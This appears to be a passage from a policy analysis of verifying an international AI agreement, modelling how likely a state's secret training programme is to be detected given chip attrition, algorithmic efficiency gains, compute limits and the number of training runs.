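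Long programmes also wear out their hardware. The commenter who made the 70% guess believes that most chips break after about five years of use. At the worst-case failure rate taken from Meta's Llama 3 run, only 18% of a cluster's chips would survive a decade, and the state would have to buy replacements in secret or accept slower research. At a tenth of that rate, 84% would survive. Assuming a constant hazard rate also understates the chance of detecting a slow project if lie detectors and auditing tools improve during its lifetime.

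The number of chips a project needs could also fall suddenly. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader said that if researchers found a far more efficient way to train AI, and the American and Chinese governments both knew the method, each could run it in secret without the other noticing. Almost every signature that grows with the cluster would then be useless to verifiers. Another reader thought such a discovery unlikely because most progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, which the agreement would control.

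### Where the single-run model still applies

The objection has less force against an agreement with a fixed limit on training compute. MIRI's draft makes any run above 10^24 FLOP a violation, whatever the state hopes to achieve afterwards, and that run has a known size and an end. A state that copied published methods would also know roughly how much compute it needed. Under Plan A, the limit applies to what models can do and rises over time. A cheater has to stay ahead of it, so cheating is better described as a research programme.

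Much of the single-run theory also applies to a programme of many runs if the total amount of computing is known. Setup exposure aside, the safest cluster size is the same for ten runs of 10^26 FLOP as for one, but the cluster is exposed for ten times as long. In the example with β = 2, the lowest chance of detection rises from 15% for one run to 79% for ten.
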